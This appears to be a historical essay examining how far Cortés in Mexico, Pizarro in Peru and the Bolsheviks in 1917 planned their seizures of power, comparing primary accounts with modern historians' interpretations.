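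Velázquez responded by sending Pánfilo de Narváez with eighteen ships, 800 men and 80 horses, under orders to remove Cortés. The fleet arrived in spring 1520. Cortés had known for months that the governor might send someone. He also foresaw that the Mexica might rebel if he left, but he judged Narváez the greater danger. He marched to the coast, attacked at night with 250 men and captured Narváez, losing two men. Most of Narváez's soldiers then joined him.

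Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, the captain Cortés had left in charge, had massacred Mexica nobles during a religious dance, and the city had risen up. In explaining the uprising to the king, Cortés says the Mexica hoped to profit from a fight among the Spaniards and does not mention the massacre. When he got back in late June, he found the streets quiet and sent a messenger to Veracruz to report that all was well, but the messenger returned half an hour later, bruised and wounded.

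Cortés had prepared for one emergency, being trapped in Tenochtitlan by the Mexica. The city stood in a lake and its causeways had removable bridges, so he had built a few small sailing ships. He counted four, while *Cortés Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (Fitch, 2004) gives three. The Mexica burned them while he was away. On 30 June Moctezuma died. The Spaniards said that his own people had stoned him, while indigenous chroniclers said that the Spaniards had stabbed him. That night Cortés and his men fled along a causeway. He put the Spanish dead at 150, but Bernal Díaz, a soldier who was there, later put them at more than 800 for the whole retreat. Many of their Tlaxcalan allies also died.

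### The siege

The survivors headed for Tlaxcala. Cortés admits that he did not know whether the Tlaxcalans would take them in or kill them. The Tlaxcalans took them in, and that decision probably mattered more than any Cortés made that year. His men begged him to retreat to the coast, but he refused because he thought his allies would desert him if he looked afraid.

The flight had shown him that an army on the causeways was helpless while the Mexica controlled the water. By 30 October 1520, when he dated his second letter, he was having parts made for twelve brigantines, which porters would carry over the mountains and his carpenters would assemble beside the lake. He had also sent to Hispaniola for horses, crossbows and gunpowder. He wrote most of his accounts of his own foresight after he knew the outcome, but he recorded this plan before he knew how the siege would end, even if he kept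 altering the letter until he sent it in March 1521.

Cortés's third letter, included in the 1908 edition *Letters of Cortes*, describes how he carried out the plan. He first subdued the towns between Tlaxcala and the coast so that supplies could reach him. In late December he told the Tlaxcalan lords that he would send for the ships' parts once he was in Texcoco, a lakeshore city he had not yet entered. From Texcoco he marched around the lakes to collect information. More than 8,000 local labourers a day worked for fifty days on a canal over twelve feet deep, and he launched thirteen brigantines on 28 April 1521.

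In May Cortés sent three divisions to occupy towns at the ends of the causeways and put 300 men aboard the ships. The captains first broke the aqueduct that brought fresh water to Tenochtitlan. The ships could then protect the causeways and stop canoes from bringing in food.

Several things went differently from the plan. A storm had driven another Spaniard's expedition into port, and its captain and some 120 men had joined Cortés. He had to execute a Tlaxcalan general, Xicotencatl, for leaving the army. On 30 June, a year after the flight, the defenders trapped an assault party and captured dozens of Spaniards, and many allies went home for a time. Other towns joined the attackers during the siege. *Cortés Wins New Indian Allies* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces Cortés's account of how the lakeside city of Xochimilco and several Otomí villages offered their help. The Mexica would not surrender,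 so Cortés pulled their city down as he advanced. He captured their last ruler, Cuauhtémoc, on 13 August.

At least six months before the siege began, Cortés had decided to attack from the lake with ships. He planned no other part of the conquest nearly as thoroughly, and he began planning this attack only after his improvised occupation had collapsed.

### How many people fought?

Nearly all the early figures are Cortés's own:

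| Occasion | Spaniards | Local allies |
|---|---|---|
| March inland, August 1519 | 300 foot, 15 horse | Some Cempoalans |
| Approach to Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | No new count | More than 4,000 |
| Attack on Narváez, May 1520 | 250 | No count |
| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | 500 foot, 70 horse, plus the garrison | No count |
| Review in Tlaxcala, December 1520 | 550 foot, 40 horse | No count |
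| Siege, April and May 1521 | More than 800 foot, 86 horse | More than 75,000 |

Cortés's figures for Spanish troops are fairly credible when they come from troop reviews, where he was counting his own men, and less so elsewhere. He says he left 500 men in Tenochtitlan when he went to fight Narváez, which is more than he had marched inland with, so he may have been counting allies. His figures for other people are much less credible. He claims that more than 149,000 Tlaxcalans attacked his camp in a single day, and he reports no Spanish deaths.

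The Tlaxcalan captains told Cortés that they had brought over 50,000 men for the siege. The historian Matthew Restall thinks the allied force was larger. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he estimates that one soldier in 200 was Spanish. With his figure of 980 Spaniards at the end, this would mean nearly 200,000 attackers, who would have been very hard to feed. Restall also estimates that between 2,600 and 3,000 Spaniards landed in Mexico during the war and that about two-thirds of them died. If he is right, the familiar story of a few hundred conquerors leaves out most of the Spaniards and nearly all of their allies.

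### Why the letters overstate foresight

Cortés had defied his superior and could have faced execution as a traitor. Elliott reads his letters as a legal defence addressed to the king, the one person who could pardon him. Cortés had reasons to claim more control than he had. By the time he finished the second letter, he had won an empire for the king and lost it again, so he had to persuade the king that the loss was temporary and other people's fault. He also needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted voluntarily, because if the Mexica were already the king's subjects, their resistance was rebellion and Cortés could lawfully make war on them.

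Cortés's account of the march shows how easily he could claim foresight he didn't have. He describes three attacks planned against him between Cholula and Tenochtitlan, which he says he avoided by choosing a different road or being on his guard. He may have been right about some of them, but since no attack took place, nobody could prove him wrong.

At Veracruz, by contrast, Cortés concealed how much of the change of plan he had arranged, because he wanted the king to think that the soldiers had forced it on him. The letters probably understate his planning against Velázquez and overstate his planning against Moctezuma.

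Later writers repeated his version. Restall (2016) notes in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés* that Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain and secretary, relied heavily on the letters for his history of the conquest. Gómara's agreement with Cortés is therefore often not independent support.

### The strategist and his critics

Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Mexico* (1843) did the most to establish the heroic version in English, and one of its chapter headings praises the "Wise Policy of Cortes". In Elliott's more careful version, Cortés had one clear objective from Easter 1519, to reach Moctezuma and make him accept the king's authority, and improvised with great political skill to achieve it. This version is easier to defend than one in which Cortés followed a detailed master plan.

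Restall rejects even much of this in his 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. He calls the story of Moctezuma's surrender "one of human history's great lies", according to HistoryNet. In his view, Cortés was an ordinary man who had taken no part in earlier conquests, and Moctezuma let the Spaniards in because he wanted them there. Restall points out that no document written by any of the captains survives from their 235 days in the city, although they were rebels who needed a paper trail and Cortés was a former notary. He infers that Moctezuma was in charge until close to the end. Cañizares-Esguerra, in a review also titled *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, thinks this challenges every existing history of the conquest, because they all assume that Cortés led it.

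Restall's doubts about Cortés's letters are better founded than some of his alternative explanations. He suggests that Moctezuma, who kept a zoo, wanted to add the Spaniards to his collection, which reviewers in Letras Libres and The New York Review of Books found hard to accept. The missing documents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Cortés says he lost all his papers in the flight. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also objects that several other Spaniards testified that Moctezuma had accepted the king's authority, including witnesses who were trying to discredit Cortés in the 1520s. But even Cortés's enemies among the conquerors stood to gain from this story, since their own rewards depended on the conquest having been lawful. Moctezuma may have made a polite speech that the Spaniards chose to hear as a surrender.

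### Did Tlaxcala use the Spaniards?

Other historians credit the planning to the people Cortés called his allies. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews several of their books, including one by Stefan Rinke. He treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which groups such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful to them. Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" is misleading, because local leaders often started the alliances.

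Even Cortés's letters suggest that Indigenous allies shaped much of his campaign. Cempoalans sent him to Tlaxcala. Tlaxcalans warned him about Cholula, housed him after his defeat and fought in the siege to take revenge on the Mexica. They had wanted to break Mexica power long before he arrived, and they supplied most of the army that broke it.

It is harder to show that the Tlaxcalans had a plan. They first tried to kill the Spaniards, and changed course when that failed. They remained divided afterwards, as Xicotencatl, who had led the early attacks, kept opposing the alliance in their councils. If they were the real strategists, they also misjudged what their partners would do after the victory. "Opportunism" seems a better word for their choice in 1519, and "replanning" for their decision to take Cortés back in 1520. Their own accounts also need some caution, because Tlaxcala later petitioned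 the crown for privileges as a loyal ally, which gave its leaders reason to play down the early fighting.

### Steel, horses, smallpox and allies

The Spaniards' weapons and horses helped them most in the open. Cortés calls the horses his greatest security after God. A captured Tlaxcalan told him that the Tlaxcalan general had switched to a night attack because his men would then have less to fear from Spanish horses, guns and swords. These advantages let a small force survive large battles, which helps explain why the Tlaxcalans considered the Spaniards valuable as allies.

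Cortés had nearly as many horses in June 1520, when the Mexica drove him out, as in April 1521. Counting the garrison, he may have had as many Spaniards too. Steel and horses can't explain why he lost the first time and won the second. By 1521 he had the brigantines and many more allies, and smallpox had struck the Mexica.

Narváez's fleet probably brought the disease, since an epidemic was raging in Cuba when it sailed. The disease reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had succeeded Moctezuma. It came too late to explain the Spaniards' entry into the city or their survival in Tlaxcala. It must have weakened the city before the siege, but nobody counted the dead, and the Spaniards' allies were dying too, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had supported Cortés most strongly. Cortés gained political influence from these deaths, because Cholula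 and Tlaxcala asked him to approve successors to their dead lords. Disease helped Spanish rule even more afterwards. The population fell by about 90 per cent over some eighty years, according to The New York Review of Books, and most of that loss came after the conquest.

The evidence best supports the allies as Cortés's most important advantage, because he depended on them at nearly every stage. They guided and fed him, gave him a refuge, dug his canal, carried his brigantines and did most of the fighting. But his advantages depended on each other, so it would be a mistake to give each a percentage of the credit. The brigantines would have been useless without porters, and the allies had fought the Mexica for decades without taking Tenochtitlan.

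### A firm aim and two different routes

Cortés probably left Cuba meaning to conquer and settle somewhere, and by the spring of 1519 he had chosen Moctezuma's empire as his target, but not his route. When he grounded the ships, he had planned few of the later decisive steps beyond reaching Moctezuma. He improvised the peace with Tlaxcala, the attack on Narváez and the retreat, and he seems to have decided to seize Moctezuma only after seeing the city. From the autumn of 1520 he was following a real plan. He decided on the ships and the blockade for this second attempt well before he needed them, so scoring the two attempts together would hide how much they differed.

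Many of Cortés's advantages existed before he arrived, above all the hostility of Cempoala and Tlaxcala towards the Mexica. He brought horses and steel, but smallpox and most of his reinforcements came with other people's expeditions. He was also lucky to survive to make a second attempt, since other captains died on similar expeditions.

Cortés did learn from what had worked. In December 1521 a royal official landed with orders to take over the government. Cortés avoided meeting him and repeated the method he had used at Veracruz. He quickly founded another town, and representatives of all his towns then met the official and told him, with every sign of respect for the king, that they would not comply. The official took the next ship back to Hispaniola.

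## Did Pizarro need a plan of his own in Peru?

Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa on 16 November 1532, one day after first seeing his army. Pizarro had 168 men and had heard of Atahualpa only that year, so he can't have planned the capture for long. But Spaniards in the Americas had been seizing local rulers since the 1490s, and Pizarro had been there for thirty years. If a familiar method can take the place of advance planning, it probably did so in Peru.

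### A procedure older than Pizarro

Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that a few exceptional men did not make the conquest. He and James Lockhart, who traced the lives of Pizarro's companions in *The Men of Cajamarca*, both find that conquerors followed much the same procedure from one place to the next:

- The leader gets a licence from the crown or a governor, and uses legal forms, such as founding a town, to cover what the licence doesn't allow.
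- He captures local people and has them trained as interpreters.
- He allies with groups that have a quarrel with their neighbours or rulers.
- He uses violence in public to frighten the people who see it or hear of it.
- He seizes the ruler and gives orders through him.

Cortés's seizure of Moctezuma was the most famous precedent for capturing a ruler, but Pizarro could have learned the method without it. On Hispaniola in the 1490s, Alonso de Ojeda captured the chief Caonabo, reportedly by persuading him to try on a pair of polished manacles. In 1503 the island's governor, Nicolás de Ovando, visited the lords of Xaragua as their guest. At a signal his men attacked, burned many of the lords alive in a house and took their ruler, Anacaona, away to hang her. Pizarro had come to the island with Ovando the year before. He later served in Panama under Vasco Núñez de Balboa, who captured chiefs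 and made allies of some.

Pizarro had himself already captured a ruler on the way to Cajamarca. According to one eyewitness, he told the captive Atahualpa that he had imprisoned the lord of an island and then freed him so that he would be loyal.

### Eight years of preparation

Pizarro formed a partnership in Panama with another soldier, Diego de Almagro, and a priest, Hernando de Luque. His first voyage south, in 1524, ended in hunger and fighting on the coast of what is now Colombia. On the second, from 1526 to 1528, his pilot captured a trading raft carrying gold, silver and fine cloth. Pizarro then reached Tumbes, an orderly Inca town on the coast. He brought back several boys to train as interpreters and took them to Spain.

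In 1529 the crown made Pizarro governor of the land he proposed to conquer. The archaeologist Covey (2019) writes in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* that the terms allowed him to take 250 Spaniards and required him to approach native rulers peacefully and try to win their support. He broke the agreement repeatedly by sailing from Spain without permission and with too few men, recruiting the wrong kind of men in Panama, and leaving for Peru after the agreed date.

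Pizarro was counting on Tumbes as a base, but when he arrived in 1532, the town lay in ruins and its people were in revolt. His young cousin Pedro Pizarro recalls in *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru* that the soldiers cursed Pizarro for bringing them there. The royal treasurer had already tried to slip away by ship. Hernando de Soto, a captain who had brought reinforcements from Nicaragua, tried half-heartedly to lead his own men off towards Quito. A local man told Pizarro about Cuzco, a great city full of gold and silver where the lord of the whole country lived, but the soldiers assumed Pizarro had coached him.

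After eight years Pizarro had a licence, interpreters, horses and a few relatives he could trust, but he was still finding out who ruled the country.

### A war that ended as he arrived

The emperor Huayna Capac had died in the north in about 1527, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. Another son, Huascar, became ruler in Cuzco. Atahualpa, a half-brother in Quito, had their father's veteran troops, and the two went to war. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huascar near Cuzco. Hernando Pizarro wrote in his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*, a year after the ambush, that his brother Francisco was halfway across the mountains to Cajamarca when Atahualpa's messengers told him of Huascar's capture.

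Pizarro did nothing to cause the Inca civil war, but he tried to use it as soon as he heard of it. He let people on the coast believe that he was coming to help Huascar, and told Atahualpa's envoys that he would help Atahualpa. Cortés had encouraged both sides in the same way in Mexico.

Some of Pizarro's men wanted to take the easier coastal road south. He refused because he thought the local people would take it for fear. The mountain road he chose was a gamble because it led straight to the largest army in the country. Hernando admits that Atahualpa could easily have stopped them in the passes, where horses could not leave the road, but Atahualpa left them undefended. One of his nobles had visited the Spaniards, counted about 190 of them and asked them to draw their swords for him. Pedro Pizarro says the noble reported that they were frightened robbers who would run when they saw Atahualpa's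 army.

### Cajamarca, 15 and 16 November

Pizarro entered Cajamarca late on Friday afternoon and found it almost empty. Atahualpa's tents stood about five kilometres away, with perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 men by Spanish estimates. Pizarro sent Soto with fifteen or twenty horsemen to invite Atahualpa to visit. His brother Hernando thought they were too few to defend themselves and followed with twenty more. Atahualpa gave the two captains maize beer and said he would come the next day. Meanwhile it had begun to hail, so Pizarro moved his men indoors. He put his artillery in a small fort overlooking the square.

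The accounts disagree about when Pizarro decided on an ambush. Covey thinks the Spaniards started setting the trap on Friday evening, while Soto was still in the Inca camp. The position of the guns fits this, though it would have suited defence equally well. Pedro Pizarro, who was there as a page of about seventeen, says his cousin arranged the troops after dawn on Saturday. Hernando Pizarro says the horsemen were to stay armed and mounted "until the intentions of Atabaliva were known". Pizarro had probably thought of seizing Atahualpa by Friday night, given how often Spaniards had seized local rulers, but he may not have decided until Saturday.

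On Saturday morning a messenger announced that Atahualpa would bring armed men, because the Spaniards had come armed to his camp. Pizarro answered that Atahualpa could come as he liked. At about noon the Inca procession set out. The Spaniards hid in the long halls around the square, with bells on their horses to frighten the Incas. Pizarro kept about twenty foot soldiers with him to take Atahualpa alive. Pedro Pizarro had heard that many of the Spaniards wet themselves in terror.

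Late in the afternoon Atahualpa stopped just outside the town, put up his tents and sent word that he would sleep there. Nobody had planned for this, and it might have ruined the ambush. The Spaniards had already spent one night on watch and would have had to spend another with the whole Inca army beside them. Pizarro replied that he would not eat supper until Atahualpa came. Atahualpa changed his mind, left his armed troops behind and entered with five or six thousand attendants who, according to Hernando, carried only slings, stones and small darts under their shirts.

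The friar Vicente de Valverde walked out with an interpreter and a religious book. Atahualpa threw the book on the ground and demanded the return of everything the Spaniards had taken on their march. Pizarro gave the signal, the guns fired, and the horsemen charged out of the halls. Pizarro could see two litters but didn't know which was Atahualpa's, so he attacked one and sent his brother Juan to the other. New bearers kept taking the places of the dead until several Spaniards tipped Atahualpa's litter over. Pizarro cut his hand stopping one of his men from stabbing Atahualpa. The fight lasted about half an hour, and the Spaniards killed some 2,000 people without losing a man.

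The only accounts of Atahualpa's reasons for coming are from the men who ambushed him. Hernando reports that Atahualpa blamed the noble who had visited the Spaniards and told him that 200 Indians could defeat them all. Pedro Pizarro says Atahualpa had sent 20,000 soldiers with ropes to wait behind the town and catch the Spaniards when they ran. Covey thinks Atahualpa took the beer as a sign that the strangers were now his subjects, and came to confirm it. These explanations are compatible. Atahualpa seems to have expected the Spaniards to either submit or flee, so he prepared for both, and he probably never considered that so few men would attack.

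The template worked so well partly because Pizarro's men had decades of Spanish experience to draw on, while Atahualpa had apparently never heard what the Spanish had done at Xaragua or to Moctezuma. A ruler who knew the trick would have been much harder to fool.

### The ransom and the execution

Atahualpa offered to fill a room with gold to a line about one and a half times a man's height, and then twice with silver. The Spaniards understood the offer at once. Covey points out that Iberian knights had long held noble prisoners for ransom, and that Charles V's forces had recently captured the king of France and forced the pope to surrender.

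The arrangement also kept the Spaniards alive. Atahualpa went on ruling from captivity, and his generals waited instead of attacking. Hernando rode hundreds of kilometres with about twenty horsemen and persuaded the general Chalcuchima, who reportedly had 35,000 men, to return with him to Cajamarca. In April 1533 Almagro arrived with reinforcements.

Atahualpa also used the time to act against his brother Huascar, whom Francisco Pizarro had ordered him to keep alive. Pedro Pizarro writes that Atahualpa pretended to weep and claimed his generals had already killed Huascar. When Francisco told him not to worry, Atahualpa sent the order to kill Huascar. This story may be embellished, but Hernando Pizarro also says Atahualpa had his brother killed so that Francisco could not restore him to power.

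In July 1533 the Spaniards accused Atahualpa of summoning an army to attack them, tried him hastily and executed him. Soto had gone to look for the army and found none. Pizarro then chose another prince as Inca, Tupac Huallpa, who died within months. Pizarro replaced him with Manco, a son of Huayna Capac who had survived the massacre of Huascar's family. The Spaniards entered Cuzco on 15 November 1533, exactly a year after reaching Cajamarca.

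The Spaniards had plenty of help by then. The Huanca, who lived around Jauja on the road to Cuzco, gave them soldiers, porters and food. Huanca leaders later asked the crown for rewards and used records kept on knotted cords to list what they had supplied. The Cañari, farther north, had sided with Huascar, and Atahualpa had punished them by destroying the city of Tumipampa. They fought for the Spaniards at Quito and Cuzco. Mikecz (2023), in a review of Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*, notes that conquerors tended to leave such people out when they wrote home asking for honours. Restall says many Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part.

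### Forty years to hold it

Pizarro needed an afternoon to capture a ruler, but the Spaniards needed another forty years to subdue the last independent Incas.

Manco cooperated at first, but Pizarro's brothers imprisoned and abused him and demanded gold. In April 1536 he persuaded Hernando to let him leave Cuzco by promising to fetch a golden statue, and in May he came back with an enormous army. Fewer than 200 Spaniards and their Indigenous allies held out in the city for ten months. Another Inca army attacked Lima, Pizarro's new capital. Hernando had reasonably feared the mountain passes in 1532, and Manco's commanders now trapped several relief columns in gorges, rolled rocks down on them and killed well over a hundred Spaniards.

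Manco had seen what happened to Atahualpa and didn't give the Spaniards another chance to seize him. But his soldiers were also farmers, and many went home to plant. He gave up the siege in early 1537, as Almagro was returning from an expedition to Chile, and withdrew to Vilcabamba, a forested region north-west of Cuzco.

Almagro then seized Cuzco from Pizarro's brothers. He had resented Pizarro since the agreement of 1529, which made Pizarro governor and gave Almagro much less. Hernando Pizarro defeated him in April 1538 and had him executed. Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541 and lost a battle to the crown's forces the next year. Another brother, Gonzalo, led a revolt in which the rebels killed the king's viceroy. Royal forces captured and executed Gonzalo in 1548. The 1529 agreement was one of the few things Pizarro had settled well in advance, and its division of the rewards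 helped start the quarrel that led to his murder.

Manco took in some of Almagro's fugitive supporters, who murdered him in the mid-1540s. His sons kept an independent court at Vilcabamba until 1572, when the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army there. Toledo's men captured Tupac Amaru, the last of Manco's sons to rule, and beheaded him in Cuzco.

The template worked much better for the seizure than for what followed. Capturing Atahualpa gave Pizarro control of armies that still obeyed one man. Once the Spaniards killed him, nobody else could order those armies to hold back, and several of his generals fought on. The Spaniards then had to deal with rival Inca families, subject peoples who wanted their own rewards, and each other. They had precedents for appointing a compliant ruler, but could learn little from them about keeping his obedience.

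### War or disease?

Pedro Pizarro, a veteran of the conquest writing in 1571, was sure that the Spaniards had been lucky. He thought they could never have won if Huayna Capac had been alive, and that without the war between Huayna Capac's sons they would have needed a thousand men, when nobody could have raised even five hundred. This is only his opinion almost forty years later, but it went against his interest, since he was still asking for rewards for his part in the conquest.

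The war helped Pizarro in two ways. It made enemies for Atahualpa, especially among Huascar's relatives and the Cañari, who had a reason to help whoever removed him. It had also put him at Cajamarca, within Pizarro's reach, while his best generals were far away in the south. But the war was nearly over, and Atahualpa had won. Mikecz asks whether there is any reason to doubt that Atahualpa would have secured the empire if Pizarro had not captured him. If Mikecz is right, Pizarro had a fairly short time to take advantage of the war.

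Covey calls Atahualpa a rebel warlord with no legitimate claim to the throne. Mikecz replies that Europeans often misapplied their own ideas of legitimacy to the Incas. Atahualpa's actual authority matters more than his title for explaining how the conquest worked. While Atahualpa was a prisoner, his generals sent gold and killed Huascar on his orders, so he clearly controlled the most important army. People in Cuzco were much less attached to him, which may be why many accepted Manco and the Spaniards.

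Smallpox could explain the war itself if it killed Huayna Capac and his heir. Pedro Pizarro says it killed Huayna Capac, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory", unlike the evidence for Mexico. In July 2026 geneticists reported smallpox DNA in two people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile, the first direct molecular evidence of the disease there in early colonial times. The two died between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas*. That range is too wide to show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* describes the evidence about Huayna Capac's death as still inconclusive.

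Even if smallpox did kill him, the war depended on his dying without a secure heir, which could have happened in other ways. The evidence that disease helped the Spaniards later is much better. Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in some thirty years, which he blames on forced labour, hunger and violence as well as disease. The decline must have made it harder for the Incas to raise another army like Manco's.

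Historians also disagree about how much of the conquest was over by the end of 1533. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) made Cajamarca famous as a demonstration of European advantages. Cajamarca is a poor demonstration, because the Spaniards attacked attendants who carried hardly any weapons. The sieges and marches that followed are better evidence for the value of horses and steel, although Indigenous allies fought in most of them. John Hemming's *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970) treats Atahualpa's capture as one important moment in a long conquest. Mumford (2022), reviewing Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*, finds that it describes both a rapid Inca collapse and a slow building of the colonial state. Gonzalo Lamana, in *Domination without Dominance* (2008), argues that for about two decades the Spaniards had power in Peru but could not make Andeans accept it on Spanish terms. The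 view that the conquest was long fits the events after 1536 much better than Diamond's view does.

### What the template replaced

Pizarro's aim, to conquer and govern Peru, was fixed by 1529. His route was fixed only as far as Tumbes. Most of the later steps were late choices, but few of them were new:

| Step | When Pizarro chose it | Earlier Spanish example |
|---|---|---|
| Get a royal licence | 1528–29 | Standard practice |
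| Train interpreters | By 1528 | Common since Columbus |
| March inland to the ruler | Autumn 1532 | Cortés in Mexico |
| Seize the ruler | Probably the night before, or that morning | Hispaniola, Panama, Mexico |
| Coax him into the square before dark | Within the last few hours | None that matches closely |
| Rule through a chosen successor | After the capture | Mexico |
| Ally with the Huanca and Cañari | After the capture | Tlaxcala |

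If the departure from Panama counts as the first irreversible act, Pizarro had specified two of the seven steps beforehand. If the ambush counts instead, he had specified five, but two of them no more than a day ahead. By either count, his planning was shallow when it mattered most. He improvised the invitation to supper and took most of the rest from earlier conquests.

Pizarro's existing advantages were at least as important as any plan. He found an empire that one man could command, and many people who hated that man or the Incas in general. The Incas also had good roads and full storehouses, which were as useful to an invading army as to their own.

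Soto's later career suggests that the template worked poorly without those conditions. He had been at Cajamarca, came home rich and got his own royal licence to conquer Florida. He landed in 1539 with about 600 men, several times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca, and repeatedly seized chiefs to get food and porters. But he found many separate chiefdoms, so each captive gave him control of only a small area, and some chiefs' followers fought back. In 1540, while he was holding the chief Tascalusa, Tascalusa's people ambushed him at Mabila and seriously damaged his army. He died beside the Mississippi in 1542 without having conquered anything.

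## Was the October Revolution planned?

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd, then the Russian capital, on 25 October 1917 (7 November in the Western calendar). Their leader, Vladimir Lenin, had written down his theory of how to seize power nearly six weeks earlier. But his colleagues rejected his first plan, and it left out several of the most important steps.

The tsar had fallen in February. A Provisional Government, led from July by Alexander Kerensky, shared power uneasily with the soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers. In early July armed soldiers, sailors and workers demonstrated in Petrograd to demand that the soviets take over. The government regained control within days and accused Lenin of being a German agent. He spent 111 days in hiding, as Trotsky notes in *The History of the Russian Revolution*. In late August General Lavr Kornilov attempted a coup from the right. The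 Bolsheviks helped stop him and soon won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet.

### Lenin's letters and two votes

In a letter of 12 September, translated as *Lenin Calls for Insurrection*, Lenin told the party's committees that they could and must take power. He wrote a second letter, *Marxism and Insurrection*, over the next two days. He argued that a rising must rely on the working class and not on a conspiracy. It must also come during a popular upsurge, when the enemy and the revolution's half-hearted friends are wavering most. He thought that none of these conditions had been met in July but that all of them were met now. Once they were met, revolutionaries had to treat insurrection as an art, a phrase he took from Marx.

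Lenin gave an example of how the party could seize power, though he said it was only an illustration. The party should set up a headquarters, move reliable regiments to the most important points and occupy the Peter and Paul Fortress. It should surround the theatre where a conference of left-wing parties was meeting, arrest the government and the general staff, and seize the telegraph and the telephone exchange. Lenin left the choice of day to people in touch with the workers and soldiers, according to his biographer Cliff, a British Trotskyist.

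The Central Committee dismissed Lenin's letters. He then suggested starting the uprising in Moscow, and later in Helsinki. In another letter, on 1 October, he told the committee that delay was becoming "positively criminal".

On 10 October Lenin came out of hiding to argue for an uprising in person. The minutes, published as *Meeting of the Central Committee of the R.S.D.L.P.(B.)* (1922), record him saying that the political situation was ripe and that the party should turn to the technical side. The committee voted ten to two that an armed uprising was "on the order of the day". Its resolution set no date or targets and named no commander.

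Five days later, local organisers reported on whether people would rise. Cliff reproduces the minutes in *Lenin 2* and counts nineteen district reports, including one from a district whose committee had six rifles. Eight organisers thought people were ready to fight, six could not tell, and five said there was no desire to come out.

The Central Committee met again on 16 October with a wider group and supported Lenin's resolution by 20 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Those present disagreed about what it meant. Vladimir Milyutin took it as a general orientation. V. Volodarsky said that if it was an order, they had already disobeyed it. Grigory Zinoviev moved to forbid any action until the party had consulted its delegates to the coming national Congress of Soviets, but his motion lost by 15 votes to 6.

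The party did not keep its intentions secret. On 18 October Lev Kamenev, who with Zinoviev had voted against the uprising, attacked the idea in a non-party newspaper. Lenin wanted both men expelled, but over the next three days he used the party's own newspaper to argue for an uprising, and Kerensky later read parts of Lenin's article aloud to a public assembly. Luttwak's plotters could hardly have survived such publicity, but the Bolsheviks did because the government could no longer rely on the soldiers in its capital.

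### A committee for defence

The government had promised in the spring not to move the regiments that had helped overthrow the tsar. On 5 October Kerensky ordered preparations to send much of the garrison to the front. The soldiers did not want to go, and many suspected that he meant to surrender Petrograd to the Germans to crush the revolution.

On 9 October the Petrograd Soviet resolved to form a committee to examine the government's troop movements. The Mensheviks, a more moderate socialist party, had first proposed a committee to help defend the city against the Germans. The Bolsheviks rewrote the proposal to include defence against enemies at home. The committee became the Military Revolutionary Committee, in which Bolsheviks predominated but which also included Left Socialist Revolutionaries, the radical wing of the main peasant party.

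Leon Trotsky, who chaired the Soviet, understood why its name mattered. He divides the party's supporters into people who would follow the Bolsheviks anywhere, a larger group who would follow them only through the soviets, and others who followed the soviets despite the Bolsheviks. Most of the soldiers were in the second group. The organisers' reports support his account, since several organisers said that their districts would answer a call from the Soviet but not one from the party.

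Whether a regiment would act depended partly on whether it expected others to. Nikolai Podvoisky of the party's Military Organization told Lenin that units that had taken to the streets in July would do so again only if they were sure that others would too. The Soviet was the only body whose call each regiment could expect the others to obey.

On the night of 21–22 October, committee members went to the district headquarters and demanded the right to approve its orders. The commander refused. The committee then told the garrison that orders without its signature were invalid, and most regiments accepted this. On the 23rd it also won over the Peter and Paul Fortress, but that evening it drew back from an open clash with headquarters.

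### 24 October

Early the next morning government troops closed two Bolshevik newspapers. Rabinowitch (1976) describes the day almost hour by hour in *Bolsjevikerna kommer till makten*, the Swedish edition of his book on the October Revolution. Some members of the Military Revolutionary Committee wanted to begin a rising at once, but Trotsky and the majority preferred to send a company of soldiers with machine guns to reopen the printing works. The soldiers broke the government's seals at about nine, and the presses were running again within hours.

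Kerensky could find about 2,000 officer cadets, a women's battalion of fewer than 200 and a few smaller groups. He sought help from the Cossacks, who asked whether the infantry would come out too. The answer was unclear, and most declined to go alone as "live targets", according to Jacobin's *The Day That Shook the World* (2017).

That afternoon Kerensky sent cadets to raise the bridges over the Neva, which would have cut the workers' districts off from the centre. Crowds and soldiers stopped them at some of the bridges. A commissar from the committee took over the central telegraph office without a fight, because the soldiers guarding it already supported the Soviet. The committee could still describe these actions as defence.

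That evening Lenin wrote from a flat on the edge of Petrograd that delay would be fatal. Engelsberg Ideas' *Days that shake the world* recounts that he then set out for the Smolny Institute, the Soviet's headquarters, without knowing the exact position of either side. From about two in the morning, small detachments occupied stations, bridges and other key points. Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist critic of the Bolsheviks who was in the city, compared the operation to a changing of the guard. He thought that barely a tenth of the garrison took part and that the rest of Petrograd slept through it.

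### The palace and the congress

The Bolsheviks handled the Winter Palace, where the ministers were meeting, much less well. Trotsky agrees with Sukhanov that a quick attack early on the 25th would almost certainly have succeeded. The day before, the party had told Yakov Sverdlov to watch the government, but Trotsky suspects that everyone forgot about the assignment. Kerensky drove out of the city unhindered on the morning of the 25th.

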